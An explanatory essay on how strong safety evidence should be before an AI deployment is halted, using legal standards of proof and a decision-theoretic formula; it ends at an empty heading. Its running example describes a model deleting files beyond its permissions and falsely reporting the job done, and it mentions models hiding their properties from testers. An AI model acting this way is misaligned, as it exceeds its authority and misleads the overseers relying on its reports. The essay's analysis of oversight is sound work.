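# What Standard of Evidence Should Safety Findings Meet Before an AI Deployment Is Halted?

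## What it means to halt a deployment, and what counts as proof

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release, and outside researchers, governments and users keep finding problems afterwards. When a finding suggests that a model could do serious harm, someone has to decide whether to halt its deployment. There is no agreed standard for how strong the evidence must be.

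In a typical case, a team plans to release a model in a week. A tester reports that in 3 of 200 trial runs the model deleted files it had no permission to touch and then reported the job as done. The cause could be a real trait of the model, a badly worded instruction, a bug in the test setup, or chance. Finding out would take a month, and customers have already planned around the release date. OpenAI made roughly this kind of decision in September 2026, when it chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

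### Some terms from AI testing

Most of the argument is about frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, so they measure the computation used in training. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites thresholds of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53.

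An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do (its capability) or tends to do (its behaviour). Results depend a good deal on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing these out, because a capable model can look harmless if testers don't try hard enough. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model or its safeguards fail, for instance by disguising a request for weapon-making instructions. The developer describes its tests and safeguards in a system card, a report published with the model. A "safety finding" here is any stated result, from any method, that bears on whether a model is dangerous.

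A safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing for severe risks and responding to them. Most developers build theirs around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards or a halt. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is the point at which a model can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, compares twelve of these policies. Nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development, while Cohere's includes neither.

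### Stages and forms of a halt

A developer can halt a model before release, while its own staff are using it, or after release. A model that writes code and runs experiments inside a company can do damage before any customer sees it. OpenAI's framework has a higher threshold, "Critical", at which the company requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release the model.

The word "halt" covers quite different measures:

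- delaying a release, perhaps by only a few days, while staff rerun a test
- restricting access, for example to vetted customers, or with internet use switched off
- pausing training or internal use
- rolling back to an earlier version
- recalling the model, so that nobody can use it any more

Rollback and recall only work if the model runs on computers that the developer controls. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then download and copy the weights, so they can't be recalled. The last real chance to halt such a model comes before release, and a finding made a week later can do little more than warn people. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, which is one reason eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared include measures to secure model weights.

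It would be odd to demand the same evidence for every kind of halt. A three-day delay is disruptive but ends by itself, whereas a recall can break thousands of customers' products. Courts have long dealt with a similar range of measures, from stopping a car to imprisoning someone, and their vocabulary for standards of proof is the most developed available.

### Burden, standard, admissibility and weight

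The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence and who loses if that evidence is missing. Lawyers often split it into a duty to produce some evidence and a duty to persuade. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, a dispute over a disabled child's schooling, the U.S. Supreme Court started from the ordinary rule that plaintiffs lose if they fail to prove their claims, according to the excerpt in JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling [US SC]* (2005). That rule doesn't carry over directly to AI because it isn't obvious whether the plaintiff is the tester who wants to stop a release or the developer who wants to launch a new product.

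The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts on the claim. Admissibility is an earlier check on whether a piece of evidence is reliable enough to consider at all. Weight is how much the evidence counts once it is admitted. In the case of the deleted files, an anonymous screenshot with no log behind it might not be admissible. A complete log of one run would be admissible but wouldn't weigh much. Logs from two teams that independently got the same behaviour would weigh a lot more. These definitions leave open how much weight is enough and who has to produce the logs.

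Vishwarupe and colleagues propose something close to this for research papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Authors who publish their test materials could use them to support a safety claim as usual. Authors who show the materials only to confidential reviewers could make a strong but qualified claim. Authors who can't show them to anyone could still mention the result as context, but couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. The paper also distinguishes a score, such as a model refusing 94% of harmful prompts, from the conclusion that the model is "safe enough", which requires a separate standard.

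### The ladder of legal standards

The lowest standard in American law that matters here is reasonable suspicion, which allows the police to stop someone briefly. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy ran a licence plate, learned that the registered owner's driving licence had been revoked, and stopped the vehicle without knowing who was driving. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was enough, given that nothing suggested the driver was someone else. *How the Supreme Court Got It Wrong*, a comment on the ruling, repeats the courts' description of the standard as "considerably less" than a preponderance of the evidence. Probable cause, which the police need for an arrest, is a step higher.

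Preponderance of the evidence, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities, is the usual standard in civil cases. It requires the factfinder (the judge or jury) to believe that a fact is more probable than not. The criminal standard, beyond reasonable doubt, is the highest. The difference between the two decided *In re Winship* (1970). A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, and the boy faced up to six years in a training school. The judge conceded that the evidence might not meet the criminal standard, but the state's law for juveniles required only a preponderance. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because of the standard of proof, without any new evidence.

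Clear and convincing evidence lies in between. The leading case on it, *Addington v. Texas* (1979), is probably the closest legal analogy to the AI problem, because it depended on a forecast. A mother asked a court to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was ill but disputed that he was probably dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court thought a preponderance was too low a standard because he could lose his liberty, but that the criminal standard was too high because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove future danger beyond a reasonable doubt. It also pointed out that doctors and family would keep watching the patient, so there would be chances to correct a wrongful commitment.

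Part of that reasoning applies well to AI deployments. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt that a model will cause harm would prevent almost every halt, and requiring the same proof of safety would prevent almost every release, so the choice of standard would largely decide the outcome before anyone looked at the evidence. The point about correction also applies, because a short delay with a review date is easier to justify on thin evidence than a permanent withdrawal. The concern for a patient's liberty has no close counterpart, though a wrongful halt does harm people, including those who would have used the model.

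English judges have been less willing to change the standard of proof according to the stakes. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), a case about taking children into care, the House of Lords, then the highest court, applied the balance of probabilities. Baroness Hale said that neither the seriousness of the allegation nor the seriousness of the consequences should change that standard, as Family Law reported in *standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008). The Lords also held that only a proven past event can support a forecast of future harm. An AI company that followed this rule would have to ignore a 40% chance that its model had deleted those files on purpose. That seems hard to defend when the least disruptive response is a week's delay.

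### Why courts avoid percentages

Reference works sometimes attach numbers to the standards of proof: just over 50% for a preponderance, about 75% for clear and convincing evidence, and 90 to 95% for beyond reasonable doubt. Courts mostly refuse to do this. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that probable cause can't be expressed as a percentage because it depends on all the circumstances together. In a separate opinion in *Winship*, Justice Harlan quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's observation that no one has found a way to measure the intensity of human belief.

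In his 2023 lecture *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Leggatt says he thinks it makes sense to speak of the probability of a past event, meaning how far the evidence supports it. But he says there is usually no system for measuring that support, so a figure like "55%", though it looks scientific, is mostly a personal degree of belief.

Leggatt also describes a puzzle that lawyers have argued over for fifty years. A blue bus runs someone over, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that the defendant operates 80% of the blue buses in town. About two thirds of his audience thought this was enough to prove the case. Leggatt disagrees because, although the probability is above one half, too much information is missing and the evidence isn't specific to this bus. Timetables for the street would help. The same objection applies to an argument that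 a new model is probably safe because most earlier ones were.

Leggatt grants that numbers have some use, as in a case about a baby whose oxygen supply may have been switched off. A lawyer wanted the judge, Mostyn, to decide first whether someone had turned the tap, and then who. Mostyn used illustrative figures of a 55% chance that someone turned it and, if so, a 60% chance that it was a nurse by mistake and a 40% chance that it was the mother on purpose. Deciding in two steps would point to the nurse. But the overall probability is 0.55 × 0.60 = 33% for the nurse, 22% for the mother and 45% for nobody having touched the tap, so none of the three reaches one half. A safety finding often depends on similar steps, such as deciding that the event was real, that the model rather than the test setup caused it, and that it would happen again in ordinary use. A team that treats each step as settled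 because it is more likely than not can end up with a conclusion that is probably false.

Unlike a court, which can't rerun an accident, an AI tester can run the same trial a thousand times and measure how often the model misbehaves. It is still hard to quantify how much harm misbehavior at that rate would cause in the world.

### Two ways to be wrong

A developer deciding whether to halt a deployment can make two errors. It can halt a safe model or release a dangerous one. Harlan explained that courts face similar errors, convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one, and that the standard of proof shifts the balance between them. If the developer demands stronger proof of danger before it halts, it will stop fewer safe models but release more dangerous ones. Accepting weaker proof has the opposite effect, so only better evidence can reduce both errors.

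Harlan concluded that the choice of standard should reflect how bad each error is, and decision theorists have a formula for setting the standard numerically. However, the errors are not equally easy to detect. Releasing a dangerous model may cause harm that people notice. An unreleased model causes no incidents whether or not it is safe, so a developer that halts a safe model may never learn that the halt was a mistake.

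### Has danger been shown, and has safety been shown?

Failing to show that a model is dangerous is different from showing that it is safe, though people often treat them as the same. Suppose the team looks closer at the 3 bad runs in 200 and finds that in two of them the user had asked the model to "clean up the folder", which arguably covered the files. Nobody can explain the third. That hardly shows that the model is dangerous. But the tests haven't shown that it is safe either, because the other 197 runs were short tasks in an artificial setting, and customers will leave the model working for hours with access to their real accounts. With the same logs, the release goes ahead if whoever wants the halt carries the burden of proof, and the model is held back if whoever wants the release carries it.

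Courts face this situation too. Leggatt describes the case of the *Popi M*, a ship that sank in the Mediterranean in near perfect weather. Its owners, claiming on their insurance, blamed a collision with a submarine, while the insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge found a submarine collision very improbable, but he accepted it because he thought he could almost rule out the insurers' explanation. The House of Lords reversed his decision because he had overlooked the option of finding that the owners hadn't proved their case. Lord Hoffmann gave the general rule in *In re B*, saying that a court must treat a fact as having either happened or not, and that it resolves any remaining doubt against the party with the burden of proof.

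*Schaffer v. Weast* shows that the burden of proof can decide a case. The parents wanted the school district to pay for private schooling. An administrative judge first ruled for the district, then reconsidered after a federal court told him that the district carried the burden. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, he found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents, and they lost. Leggatt doubts that evidence is ever exactly balanced and thinks the burden matters mainly when the evidence is too poor to support a finding either way. For new AI models, poor evidence is probably a more common problem than balanced evidence.

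The reaction to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 fits this pattern. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, said the company was right to withhold the model and compared releasing it to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. These statements are consistent if the developer has to show that the model is safe. It might do so with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone who thinks critics must first show danger could accept the second statement and object to the halt.

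## How the costs of error set the bar

Harlan's idea is that the standard of proof should reflect how bad each error is. A short formula can express this. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss if the developer releases a dangerous model, and C the loss if it halts a safe one, with L and C in the same units. All three are hard to estimate for a real model, but the formula explains much of the disagreement about how much evidence a halt needs.

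### The rule

Releasing the model causes a loss only if it is dangerous, so the expected loss from releasing is p × L. Halting is a mistake only if the model is safe, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of halting is (1 − p) × C. The developer should halt when releasing has the higher expected loss:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, and therefore:

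p > C / (C + L)

If a dangerous release would be nine times as bad as a needless halt, the bar is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Other ratios give very different bars:

| Size of L | Halt if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| One ninth of C | 90% |
| Equal to C | 50% |
| 9 times C | 10% |
| 99 times C | 1% |
| 99,999 times C | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |

The 50% row is the preponderance standard, which is the right one only if the two errors are equally bad.

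High stakes don't by themselves lower the bar, because only the ratio of L to C matters. The Harvard legal economist Louis Kaplow makes this point about criminal trials in *Burden of Proof* (2012). The high stakes that people often cite to justify the criminal standard also make wrongful acquittals worse. Similarly, a model that could speed up medical research and also help someone build a weapon has a large L and a large C, so the bar could be high or low.

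The formula also shows why showing danger seems to require so much less evidence than showing safety. If L is 99 times C, a 1% chance of danger is enough to halt, so the developer must be 99% confident of safety before release. A critic can therefore meet the bar for a halt with a fairly weak finding, and a fairly strong set of tests may not be enough for the developer to meet the bar for release.

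### Short holds and the value of waiting

The cost of halting a safe model depends on the kind of halt. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cost $100 million and that permanently withdrawing a safe one would cost $25 million. The bar for withdrawal is then 25/(25 + 100), or 20%. If customers have already built products on the model, a recall might cost $100 million, which raises the bar to 50%. A one-month hold might cost only $1 million, which would put the bar at 1/101, or about 1%.

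That last figure is correct only if the hold prevents the whole loss. A developer that waits a month, learns nothing and then releases the model has only postponed the harm. A hold is worth its cost if something that happens during it, usually a test, could change the decision.

Suppose p is 10%. Releasing now has an expected loss of 10, and withdrawing the model for good has an expected cost of 22.5, so with only those two options the developer should release. Now add a one-month hold for a test that catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, after which the developer withdraws the model if the test flags it. The expected losses are:

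- 3 from dangerous models that the test misses (0.1 × 0.3 × 100)
- 2.25 from safe models that the developer withdraws (0.9 × 0.1 × 25)
- 0.9 from delaying safe models (0.9 × 1)

The total is 6.15, which is better than both of the other options. But if the test caught only 15% of dangerous models, a flag would raise p from 10% to about 14%, still below the 20% bar for withdrawal. The developer would release the model whatever the result, so the month would be wasted. Anyone asking for a hold should therefore be able to name the test and the result that would lead to withdrawal. If the developer keeps extending the hold, the harm from delay adds up and the bar for a hold rises towards the bar for withdrawal.

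Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) suggests a similar scale for regulation in general. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

### Where the rule comes from

The formula goes back to a 1968 article by the law professor John Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process". As Ligertwood explains in *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), Kaplan asked how sure a jury should be before it convicts. He wrote Di for the harm of convicting an innocent person and Dg for the harm of acquitting a guilty one, and concluded that the jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di). This is the rule above with Di in place of C and Dg in place of L. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better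 to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the bar is 10/11, or about 91%.

Ligertwood objects that criminal courts don't and shouldn't work like this. During a spate of burglaries, a jury following the formula might decide that acquitting the burglar would be a disaster, and that convicting a defendant with a bad record, no job and no family to support would do little harm even if he were innocent. It might then convict him on slight evidence. By law, the jury must decide only whether he did it. Ligertwood thinks the formula fits civil cases better, at least in Australia, where Justice Dixon held in a divorce case, *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw*, that the gravity of the consequences affects whether a court should be satisfied by the evidence. Baroness Hale later rejected that view for English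 care proceedings.

The burglary objection has much less force against halting an AI model, because a halt isn't a punishment for something the model did. Most of Kaplow's article is about penalties for past acts, where the standard of proof matters mainly because it changes how people behave beforehand. He treats licensing differently, because there the authority is deciding what to allow in future. He thinks it should compare expected harms and benefits, much as a doctor does when choosing a treatment. An examiner should be far surer that a driver is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before giving them an ordinary licence.

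Another difficulty with Kaplan's approach is that a court can't find someone partly liable in proportion to the probability of guilt, as *Session 13 Kaplan*, MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the article, points out. An AI developer has more options, because it can restrict a model instead of withdrawing it.

### Putting the burden on developers

The formula doesn't specify who has to produce the evidence about p. A widely discussed forum post, *Shifting the burden of proof*, argues that developers should have to show their models are safe. It responded to people who thought companies should be free to deploy a model as long as ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, couldn't find anything wrong with it.

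Part of the post's argument compares L, the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity, with C, the forgone benefit of getting safe AI a few years or decades earlier. The post also argues that the absence of a finding shouldn't count as evidence of safety by default, because testers may never have methods that find every serious danger, especially if a model has reasons to hide its properties. According to the post, developers will probably also have more money, expertise and access to models than outside auditors. If the auditors carry the burden of proof, the side with less information has to do most of the proving.

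Another argument is fairness, since the developer creates the risk and collects the revenue, while much of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to it.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) turns this into a proposal for regulation. A regulator would list categories of severe risk and set an acceptable probability for each, and developers would have to show that their activities keep each risk below that level. The paper's illustrative thresholds include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Developers could use test results and evidence about the model's internals and training, along with proof of good security and emergency planning. The precedent is nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years.

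The AI thresholds need a time period before anyone can apply them. They also imply that the harm would far exceed the cost of a needless halt. By the formula, a bar of 1 in 100,000 makes sense if the harm is about 100,000 times that cost. If the halt would cost $1 billion, the harm would have to be around $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. That isn't absurd for a catastrophic pandemic, but it would be hard to defend for most other harms.

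The best evidence that the burden of proof matters in practice comes from chemical regulation. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) describes how the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. In 35 years, the agency restricted five under that provision. Basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals on the market. Manufacturers had good reason not to test their chemicals, since a study could only give the agency evidence against them. The EU later took the opposite approach and required basic toxicity data before companies could sell a chemical in large volumes.

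If critics carried the whole burden of proof, AI developers would be similarly tempted to avoid bad findings by putting less effort into elicitation.

### Objections to shifting the burden

Nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, so a law requiring such proof would stop all releases if regulators enforced it literally. If they didn't, developers might submit thousands of pages that only a large company could produce, or prove something narrow, such as that the model never outputs a particular slur.

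The usual reply is that the developer has to show that the risk is acceptably low, which is easier than proving that it is zero. Wasil and colleagues take this position, and Sachs also rejects zero-risk standards. This answers the literal version of the objection, but a strict enough threshold is still a ban for now, because testing can't come close to establishing a risk as low as 1 in 100,000 for rare events that testers may not have imagined. The forum post more or less accepts this. It mentions proof of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", says that there is no concrete account yet of what would count, and says that people should err on the side of caution in the meantime. Anyone who wants to put the burden of proof on developers without imposing a ban has to name a threshold and a kind of evidence that could meet it.

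A careful developer that halts may lose its lead to a careless one. L should include only the harm that the halt would prevent, so this possibility lowers L and raises the bar. When L is large, the bar can stay low even if rivals would cause much of the harm anyway. For example, if L is 99 times C and half of the harm would happen regardless, the bar rises from 1% to about 2%. It reaches 10% only if rivals would cause about 91% of the harm. A rule that covers every developer in a country removes much of the problem there, but it doesn't affect developers elsewhere. This objection to halting is strongest when a company acts alone shortly before a rival releases something similar.

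If a 1% chance of danger is enough to stop a release, competitors and political opponents could easily raise false alarms to block it. Sunstein gives the example of European farmers who invoked precaution against American competitors that relied more on genetically modified crops. Kaplow thinks the risk of abuse can justify a very high standard of proof where a government might target its opponents or fabricate evidence. But he adds that those cases are hard to identify, and that applying a very high standard to all cases has serious drawbacks.

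Admissibility rules help, since an alarm without logs or a reproducible test need not halt a deployment. Tracking how earlier alarms turned out also helps. If one in 20 alarms of a certain kind proves genuine, a new one has about a 5% chance of being genuine, which exceeds a 1% threshold. If people learn that alarms can halt deployments and start raising them by the hundred, the share might fall to one in 500, or 0.2%, and an alarm of that kind would no longer justify a hold on its own.

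The remaining objection is that delay costs lives and other benefits. It belongs to a much older argument about precaution.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has many versions, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses two as standard examples. The weaker is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, where governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger is the Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials and activists. It calls for precautionary measures even where science hasn't fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

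Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, which he considers sensible and even obvious. He objects that strong versions lead "in no direction at all", because if every risk calls for precaution, the principle forbids both acting and not acting. Banning nuclear power avoids one risk but may mean burning more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water might close local water companies and leave people with private wells that contain even more arsenic. Delaying a drug protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment. Halting an AI deployment can also create risks, for example if the developer rolls back to an earlier model with weaker safeguards.

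Sachs replies that Sunstein is attacking a caricature. His version of the principle applies only to serious threats backed by credible evidence. It puts a default "hold" on the activity until the proponent shows that the risk is acceptable. A law could let the proponent do this by proving that the benefits outweigh the costs. Sachs concedes that the principle can't govern every risk.

This answers the charge of paralysis fairly well, but it brings the two sides closer than their rhetoric suggests. Once the proponent can point to benefits, the decision again depends on something like L and C, and the strong principle becomes mostly a rule about who has to make the case and what happens until they do. Sachs would disagree with part of this, because he doesn't think maximising total welfare should be the only test, particularly when the uncertainty is very deep or the harm falls unfairly.

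### Where the formula breaks down

The most common problem is that people disagree about p, the chance of danger. If one expert puts it at 0.1% and another at 20%, a bar of 1% lies between them, and the formula can't be used to determine who is right. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe rest on debatable assumptions and tend to span a very broad range. They recommend thresholds with a margin of safety, which in practice means giving more weight to the pessimistic estimates. Kaplow's licensing analysis has the same weakness, because its result depends heavily on the base rate of dangerous cases. He considers it a mistake to avoid base rates out of squeamishness, but new AI models have almost no record from which to calculate them.

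The law professor Laurence Tribe questioned this kind of reasoning more broadly, concluding in *Trial by Mathematics* that people had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods in legal proof. For AI, the formula is probably most useful for identifying the source of a disagreement. If two people both put p at 5% but disagree about a halt, they must differ over L or C, and more testing may not help them.

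A different problem arises if L has no upper limit. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, as some people think it does, the bar falls to zero and the developer would have to halt any model that isn't certainly safe, even a trivial one. But halting could also contribute to a catastrophe that the model would have helped prevent, which makes C infinite too and leaves the ratio undefined. One solution is to require some credible evidence of a specific danger before doing the calculation. Sunstein says that even strong precaution needs a minimum of scientific plausibility.

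*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) takes from aviation the principle that evidence should be more stringent when possible failures are more severe and harder to reverse. It doesn't set a numerical bar, such as aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, since AI lacks the accident statistics and well-defined failure modes that make such a number meaningful. The principle is easier to accept than a number, but it gives much less guidance to a team with a release date next week.

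Even with finite losses, the formula assumes that people care only about average losses. Sunstein points out that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. A society that feels the same way about AI catastrophes would halt models at a lower p than the formula gives.

The losses from a needless halt (C) and a dangerous release (L) fall on different people. Suppose that L is 99 times C, so the bar should be 1%, but that the company bears all of C and only a tenth of L, through lawsuits and lost customers. Its share of L is then 9.9 times C, which puts its own bar at about 9%. With a 5% chance of danger, the company would release the model and the public would want it halted, even if they agreed on all the evidence. That is a good reason for someone outside the company to decide how much weight L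 and C should get, even if the company has to supply the evidence about p.

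## How courts, medicine and aviation decide when to stop

Judges, drug regulators and aviation authorities regularly stop an activity before anyone has proved that it is dangerous. They use procedures that developed over decades, often after something went badly wrong, instead of calculating a standard of evidence from how harmful it would be to stop a safe activity or allow a dangerous one. Some of these procedures would suit AI models much better than others.

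### Expert evidence in American courts

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the families of two boys with serious birth defects sued over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug the boys' mothers had taken. The company's expert cited more than 30 published studies covering 130,000 patients, none of which had found that the drug caused birth defects. Eight experts for the families said it could, based on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the earlier studies. The lower courts refused to consider this testimony because scientists didn't generally accept the experts' methods.

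The U.S. Supreme Court replaced that test of general acceptance and told trial judges to examine an expert's method themselves. Singh and Devi (2026), in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, list the five factors that judges now consider:

- whether anyone can test the method
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
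- whether there are standards for how people use it
- whether the relevant scientists widely accept it

A method doesn't need to satisfy all five. The families lost anyway, because the appeals court excluded their experts again under the new test.

The error rate is probably the most useful factor for AI. Suppose an automated grader, rather than a person, flagged the 3 bad runs out of 200 in the deleted-files case. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, it will produce two false flags in 200 runs on average, and three or more about a third of the time. The three flags would be weak evidence until somebody read the logs.

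Singh and Devi apply the factors to AI tools that police use, such as face recognition. They point out that vendors' trade secrets limit peer review and that error rates change as models and data change. Both problems affect safety tests too. Wide acceptance is the factor least suited to safety tests, because many AI testing methods are only a year or two old and a strict version of the factor would exclude most of them.

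Federal Rule of Evidence 702 codifies the *Daubert* approach. Since December 2023, its text has required the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been treating these conditions as relevant to how much weight to give the testimony rather than whether to admit it.

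The last condition is aimed at experts who claim more than their method can support. In AI, it would rule out a tester's conclusion from three runs that a model is scheming, as well as a developer's report of "no dangerous capability" after a test with hardly any elicitation.

However, Rule 702 exists largely to protect jurors, who have no training in the subject and hear the case once. A safety team knows the subject and can ask for more evidence later. If it discards a doubtful finding, it may lose its only warning. A test like Rule 702 therefore makes more sense for evidence that would support a permanent withdrawal than for evidence that would start an investigation.

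### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when someone presents an AI system's output without an expert. For example, a police officer could run a face-recognition program and show the jury the match without knowing how the program works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to such evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

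Rule 707 is not in force. The comments were mixed, and many people thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee decided to study a revised draft rather than advance the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest date for any version more than three years away. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

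The revised draft is still useful because AI developers often use one model to grade another's behaviour. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. Under the accompanying note, judges would ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether its records allow an audit, and whether independent evaluators can access it. A judge should usually find a result unreliable if nobody can explain how the system reached it, although validation studies showing a low error rate can make up for the missing explanation. Under these criteria, results from a grader validated only on short conversations would be weak evidence about a model that works alone for hours.

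The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which it is holding in reserve. A party that calls a recording fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to prove that the recording is more likely than not genuine. The same two steps would suit arguments about test logs. A developer that blames a bad result on a bug in the test setup should have to point to some sign of the bug before the tester has to rule it out.

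The law professor Jeffrey Bellin prefers a different solution, which *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) summarizes. Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, because that is hearsay, and Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The committee thought hearsay law was a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That objection is weaker for a model under test. If a model writes that it deleted the files to save time, testers can't put it under oath, but they can keep asking in different ways and check whether its explanation stays consistent.

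### Injunctions before trial

A preliminary injunction is an order to stop doing something until the court can hold a full trial. Judges decide whether to grant one using incomplete evidence and less formal procedures than at trial, as the Supreme Court acknowledged in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981). This makes a preliminary injunction more like a temporary halt to an AI deployment than any final verdict is.

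The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, where at least 37 species of marine mammals live. The Navy said that 40 years of such training had caused no documented injuries there, but the Navy itself predicted 564 physical injuries and 170,000 behavioural disturbances. It had already agreed to turn off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 200 yards of a ship, but a district court ordered it to do so at 2,200 yards.

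The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged. It held that anyone who wants a preliminary injunction must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. The lower courts had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which the Supreme Court considered too lenient. But it decided the case on a different ground, holding that the need for trained submarine hunters outweighed the harm to the animals even if that harm was likely.

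A strict requirement that harm be likely would be a bad rule for AI, because it sets a bar of roughly 50% however large the harm might be. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, favoured a sliding scale, which is closer to the cost formula and would let a plaintiff with a very strong case get an injunction even if harm was less likely. Brown and Fazio point out that the majority never directly addressed whether the sliding scale was still valid.

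Two other parts of the opinion apply better to AI. The Court thought it relevant that the Navy wasn't starting a new type of activity with completely unknown effects, which suggests that a plaintiff might need less evidence against something new. The Court also took seriously the harm that the injunction could cause, although nobody had yet observed it. The appeals court had called the Navy's fears speculative, and the Supreme Court replied that this is almost always true when someone asks a court to change what a defendant does. A developer's estimate of the harm from a halt deserves consideration for the same reason, but not the deference that the Court gave to senior officers, whose judgement about military needs judges have special reasons to respect.

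### The *Pfizer* judgment

EU law lets public authorities act on weaker evidence. In December 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people. An EU scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk. Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued, but the Court of First Instance rejected all its claims in 2002, according to UNEP's summary of the case.

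According to the court, authorities can act without conclusive scientific evidence of whether a risk is real or how serious it would be. But they can't act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (judgment quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law). They must first carry out a risk assessment that covers both the probability and the severity of the harm.

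This rule fits AI quite well. The worry that a model might be hiding something no test could detect applies equally to every model, so it is hypothetical in the court's sense and could not justify a halt. An unexplained deletion recorded in a complete log could justify one, even if it happened only once, because it is more than conjecture.

The same case law limits what an authority can demand before it lifts a ban. Cuatrecasas' *Case Law*, a law firm's summary of later rulings on pesticides, adds that authorities can't require proof of zero risk before relaxing a measure, because science can't supply such proof. An AI developer whose deployment has been halted could reasonably ask for the same protection.

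There are two reasons not to rely on *Pfizer* too heavily. First, the court was deciding what the EU was allowed to do, and it gave the authorities a lot of room for judgement, so the ruling doesn't show that they had to act. Second, the ban caused fairly little disruption because farmers could raise animals without the antibiotic, whereas halting a widely used AI model might disrupt hospitals and businesses.

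### Approving and withdrawing drugs

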